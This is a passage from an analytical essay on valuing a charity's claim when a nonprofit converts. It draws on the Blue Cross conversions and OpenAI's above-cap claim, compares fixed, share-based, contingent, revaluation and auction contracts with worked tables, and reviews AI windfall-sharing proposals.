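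The state approved the plan, and a legislator negotiated a promise of $5 million a year in donations for 20 years. Those payments add up to $100 million but were worth about $49 million at a discount rate of 8 percent. A new commissioner, Gary Mendoza, then reopened the matter, and in 1996 Blue Cross gave all its assets, worth about $3.2 billion, to two new foundations. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* presents this as a rise from $100 million to $3.2 billion, which exaggerates the valuation error because the $100 million was a total of negotiated donations, not an estimate of what Blue Cross was worth. The dispute was about whether Blue Cross had to give up its assets, and their value was fairly easy to establish because WellPoint's shares already traded.

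The charities also gained from the later rise in WellPoint's share price, which would have benefited other investors instead if the charities had taken a fixed payment in 1996. One of the two charities, the California HealthCare Foundation, received 80 percent of WellPoint's shares, with instructions to sell them and pass most of the proceeds to the other. The accounts in the foundation's *Health Care in California* imply that it sold shares for about $79 each in the year to February 2000, and its last 4.4 million for about $100 each a year later. *Governing* reported that the share price had tripled since the conversion.

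CareFirst, which ran Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the Washington area, agreed in 2001 to sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. Its bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, called the price fair. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found that the bank would collect $13 million if the sale closed and about $750,000 if it didn't, and criticized CareFirst's board for never considering this conflict.

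Maryland's insurance commissioner hired the investment firm Blackstone to do a separate valuation. In August 2002, Blackstone's four methods gave values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. By February 2003, share prices of similar insurers had dropped from 17.1 to 13.3 times their earnings, and Blackstone settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. WellPoint had raised its offer to $1.37 billion, still below that range.

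The commissioner put more weight on how CareFirst ran its auction. CareFirst told WellPoint that a bid of $1.2 billion was not competitive. It never asked the only other bidder, Trigon, to go higher, though Trigon testified that it was willing to. Both bids ended at $1.3 billion, so the board could choose between them on other grounds. One of the bankers wrote in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?" CareFirst's chief executive testified that he was relying on regulators to set the price. The commissioner refused the sale, so no market price ever showed whether Blackstone was right. Kansas also rejected a Blue Cross conversion around this time, according to Gray (2003).

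### Why OpenAI's price is harder to check

In the health cases, as at OpenAI, insiders influenced a price that affected their own wealth. But a health insurer was easier to value because it had subscribers, steady revenue and publicly traded competitors. The charity also usually owned the whole business, so its claim was worth as much as the business itself. At OpenAI, an appraiser who valued the company correctly would still have had to value the charity's above-cap claim separately.

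The market revealed the health regulators' mistakes within a year or two. A listing of OpenAI's shares would test the $500 billion valuation just as quickly, but it can't directly test the price of the above-cap claim, which no longer exists. If an adviser put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 2 percent and it hadn't arrived by then, that would be almost no evidence about whether the estimate was too high or too low. The chance of that result is 99 percent if the true probability was 1 percent, and 96 percent if it was 4 percent. California's regulators could also learn from PacifiCare before they dealt with Health Net, but nobody had valued a claim like the nonprofit's before.

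### Three contracts and three outcomes

A charity that can't check the probability can choose a contract that makes it matter less. Suppose a charity owns all of a company's value above $5 trillion, and three outcomes are possible. The charity can exchange its claim for one of these:

- a fixed payment of $100 billion;
- 20 percent of the shares;
- a contingent contract that pays $40 billion now, plus 37.5 percent of any company value above $2 trillion.

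All the figures are invented, in billions of dollars, and already discounted to today.

| Company's value | Chance | Old claim | Fixed payment | 20% of shares | Contingent contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 0 | 100 | 24 | 40 |
| 500 | 48% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 3,040 |
| Expected value | | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three contracts are fair if the chance of the largest outcome is 2 percent. The next table shows what each is worth if the true chance is different and the other two probabilities change in proportion.

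| Chance of the largest outcome | Old claim | Fixed payment | 20% of shares | Contingent contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| 4% | 200 | 100 | 139 | 160 |

If the true chance is 4 percent, the charity loses $100 billion by taking the fixed payment, $61 billion by taking shares, and $40 billion by taking the contingent contract. If it is 1 percent, the other owners overpay by $50 billion, $31 billion, and $20 billion, respectively. The contingent contract has the smallest error in both cases because its payments most closely match those of the old claim, but it leaves the charity with a 98 percent chance of getting only $40 billion.

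### How each contract works and how owners can evade it

Under a **proportional share**, the parties must agree on a percentage but not on the company's value. The charity and the other owners then share the tail risk in proportion. This worked for Blue Cross because it already owned 80 percent of WellPoint. OpenAI's nonprofit had no such percentage to start from, and choosing one required estimating the tail. Owners can later reduce the charity's share by issuing themselves cheap stock or moving a valuable product into another company. Investors understand ordinary shares, so this contract makes it easiest to raise capital.

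The charity also has to keep its shares. Six months after Health Net converted, a losing bidder, Qual-Med, claimed that the new foundation had agreed to sell it a 73 percent stake for about $400 million (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The foundation denied this. Such a sale would have given Qual-Med all the later gains on those shares.

A **contingent payment** gives the charity more if a stated event happens, such as reaching a profit target or a technical milestone. OpenAI's warrant is an example. The contract sets how the charity and the other owners divide the gains from unlikely, very large successes, but disputes arise over whether the event happened in time. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came 36 days late, and holders lost the payment,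 worth about $6.4 billion. They accused Bristol-Myers Squibb of deliberately causing the delay, which it denied.

Directors can also influence a share price. A company might owe the charity a payment if its shares trade above $100 on a certain date. If they are trading at $105, a $10 dividend just before that date would lower the price to about $95, and the payment would not be due. The contract should therefore add dividends back to the share price. New investors will pay less for their shares because of the promised payment, but they can estimate its cost more easily if the contract sets a maximum.

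In a **later revaluation**, the charity accepts a provisional number of shares, and an outside valuer checks the exchange afterward. If the charity's old claim was worth more than those shares, the company issues extra ones. WellPoint offered CareFirst's charities a related guarantee against a fall in its own share price. It could pay up to $850 million in stock valued at $70 a share, and would cover any shortfall with notes, a form of debt. If the price had fallen to $60, the notes would have been worth $121 million. Maryland's legislature then required an all-cash payment, which removed this risk but also any share in later growth.

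With a revaluation, the other owners bear the risk that they underpaid the charity, but only until the date of the check. If transformative AI arrives a year later, the charity gets nothing extra, so managers have a reason to delay good news until after the check. A revaluation could also cost other shareholders a great deal. If OpenAI's caps had stayed at $275 billion and the company were worth $1.25 trillion at the check, the old claim would be worth $975 billion, or 78 percent of the company, ignoring investments made since the exchange. Few people would buy shares that might be diluted that much, so the contract would probably need a limit, such as ten extra percentage points of ownership.

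A cheap form of protection from dilution gives the charity extra shares only when the company sells stock below an agreed price. A much more expensive form fixes the charity's percentage permanently, so the charity keeps the same share of extremely high values however much money the company raises. With a fixed 26 percent, the Foundation's stake would have been worth $222 billion after the March 2026 funding round instead of $190 billion. The extra $32 billion is 26 percent of the new investors' money, so the guarantee works like a 26 percent tax on raising capital. With a right to buy new shares instead, the Foundation would have needed $32 billion in cash to keep its percentage. A company can evade any of these protections by selling shares in a subsidiary.

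In an **open auction**, the winning bidder takes on the tail risk, and the charity gets a price that someone will actually pay. The Maryland regulator thought competing bidders could reveal strategic value that Blackstone's formulas would miss. Governing reports that competition raised the price of Colorado's Blue Cross plan from $100 million to $155 million. But a deal with one bidder can discourage the rest. Governing also reports that the Colorado plan would have owed the first bidder, Anthem, large fees for backing out, which put off other buyers.

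If a claim is too big for anyone to buy, the board could auction a small part and exchange the rest at the same price. Had 2 percent of OpenAI's above-cap claim sold for $3 billion, the implied value of the whole claim would have been $150 billion. Scaling up from 2 percent multiplies any error in the sale price by 50, so a competitor could have added $50 billion to the implied value by overpaying $1 billion. An auction puts no lasting limit on new investors' returns, but it takes time, and bidders would need to see the company's forecasts and the terms of its caps.

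**Keeping the above-cap claim.** The charity could sell its other interests and keep its right to profits above the caps. Nobody would have to price that right, but the charity would bear all the risk of holding it and might wait decades without being paid. Owners can avoid paying the charity by raising the caps or spending all the profits on research. New investors get no share of the profits above the caps unless the charity exempts their investment, so this contract makes it hardest to raise capital.

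A charity can also keep part of its claim. In the three-outcome example, it could keep half and take $50 billion for the rest. If the true chance of the largest outcome were 4 percent, this would leave it $50 billion worse off than keeping the whole claim, which is half the loss from taking the fixed payment.

### Proposals for AI companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's yearly output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year at present. The amount owed would depend on the company's profits relative to world output. Any AI company could sign such a contract, even one with no charity among its owners.

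O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors may legally sign because the company will probably never owe much, so the expected cost is low. But an unlikely payment can still have a high expected cost, as with OpenAI's warrant. In the three-outcome example, a promise to donate 20 percent of all value above $2 trillion has only a 2 percent chance of costing anything, yet its expected cost is $32 billion, or 6.4 percent of the company's value. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect better relations with employees, customers and governments, which could justify a cost of that size.

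*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) modeled companies racing to build AI and found another possible benefit. A company that must share its winnings has less reason to neglect safety to win. In the model, if no company was clearly ahead, a clause could often improve safety and raise every company's expected payoff. This is a reason to sign early, before one company has a clear lead.

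More recent proposals mostly involve shares. In July 2026, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to an American public fund, according to the Financial Times (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). In October, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). At the $1.5 trillion value of Anthropic's November listing, 5 percent is $75 billion.

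Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI-related revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity, in shares. The Next Web (2026) reported that former White House AI czar David Sacks called the proposal "straight up confiscation of property," and that Sanders did not expect it to pass.

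Since these are all proportional shares, nobody would have to value the companies first. But a tax paid in newly issued shares, which LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports, would dilute charities' stakes along with those of all other existing shareholders. OpenAI would have to double its number of shares to give the government half the company, which would reduce a 26 percent charitable stake to 13 percent unless Congress exempted it.

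Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. According to Fortune (2026), it covers rates of 5 percent, 10 percent and an "unprecedented" level, and its options for the last include public wealth funds and equity sharing. A company could manipulate national unemployment much less easily than its own profits. However, the framework is advice to the government, so a charity could not enforce it like a contract.

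### Whether investors would still pay

The main objection to promises like these is that investors won't fund a company that has promised to give away its largest gains. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this a valid concern, because a company that signed the clause would compete for money with companies that hadn't.

How much investors mind depends on how likely they think the largest outcome is. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what they would pay for the rest of the company in the three-outcome example.

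| Investors' estimate of the chance | Fixed payment | 20% of shares | Contingent contract | Charity keeps its claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 303 | 322 | 333 | 353 |
| 2% | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 4% | 594 | 555 | 534 | 494 |

Optimistic investors pay less than skeptics when the charity keeps its claim. Optimists usually set the price of a private company, so the objection has some force.

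The objection is more serious for new projects. Suppose spending $10 billion would add $600 billion to the largest outcome, which has a 2 percent chance of happening. The expected gain is $12 billion, so the project should go ahead. Under the contingent contract, the charity would take 37.5 percent of the gain, leaving investors with $7.5 billion in return for the $10 billion they put in. If the charity had kept its old claim, investors would get nothing. With ordinary shares, the company can sell new stock at a fair price, and the buyers share fully in the gain.

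O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that companies could donate equity instead of cash, which would let new investors avoid some of the cost. But exempting new investors makes a promise to donate easier to evade. If founders promise half of their own gains, then sell 80 percent of the company to exempt investors, the promise covers only a tenth of the company.

Investors have accepted some of these promises. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI under profit caps, although later investors wanted the caps removed. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range a month after pledging 5 percent of them, but that pledge was small, and the percentage left to investors did not depend on how well the company did.

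WellPoint's success after giving up some $3 billion is weaker evidence, because that transfer placed no claim on later investors' gains. Its general counsel told Governing that no company likes to pay so much, but that it was "beneficial to the company to resolve issues of this kind." A company that agrees to a contingent payment or a later revaluation loses part of that benefit, because investors don't know what share of the company they will own until the charity's final payment is settled.
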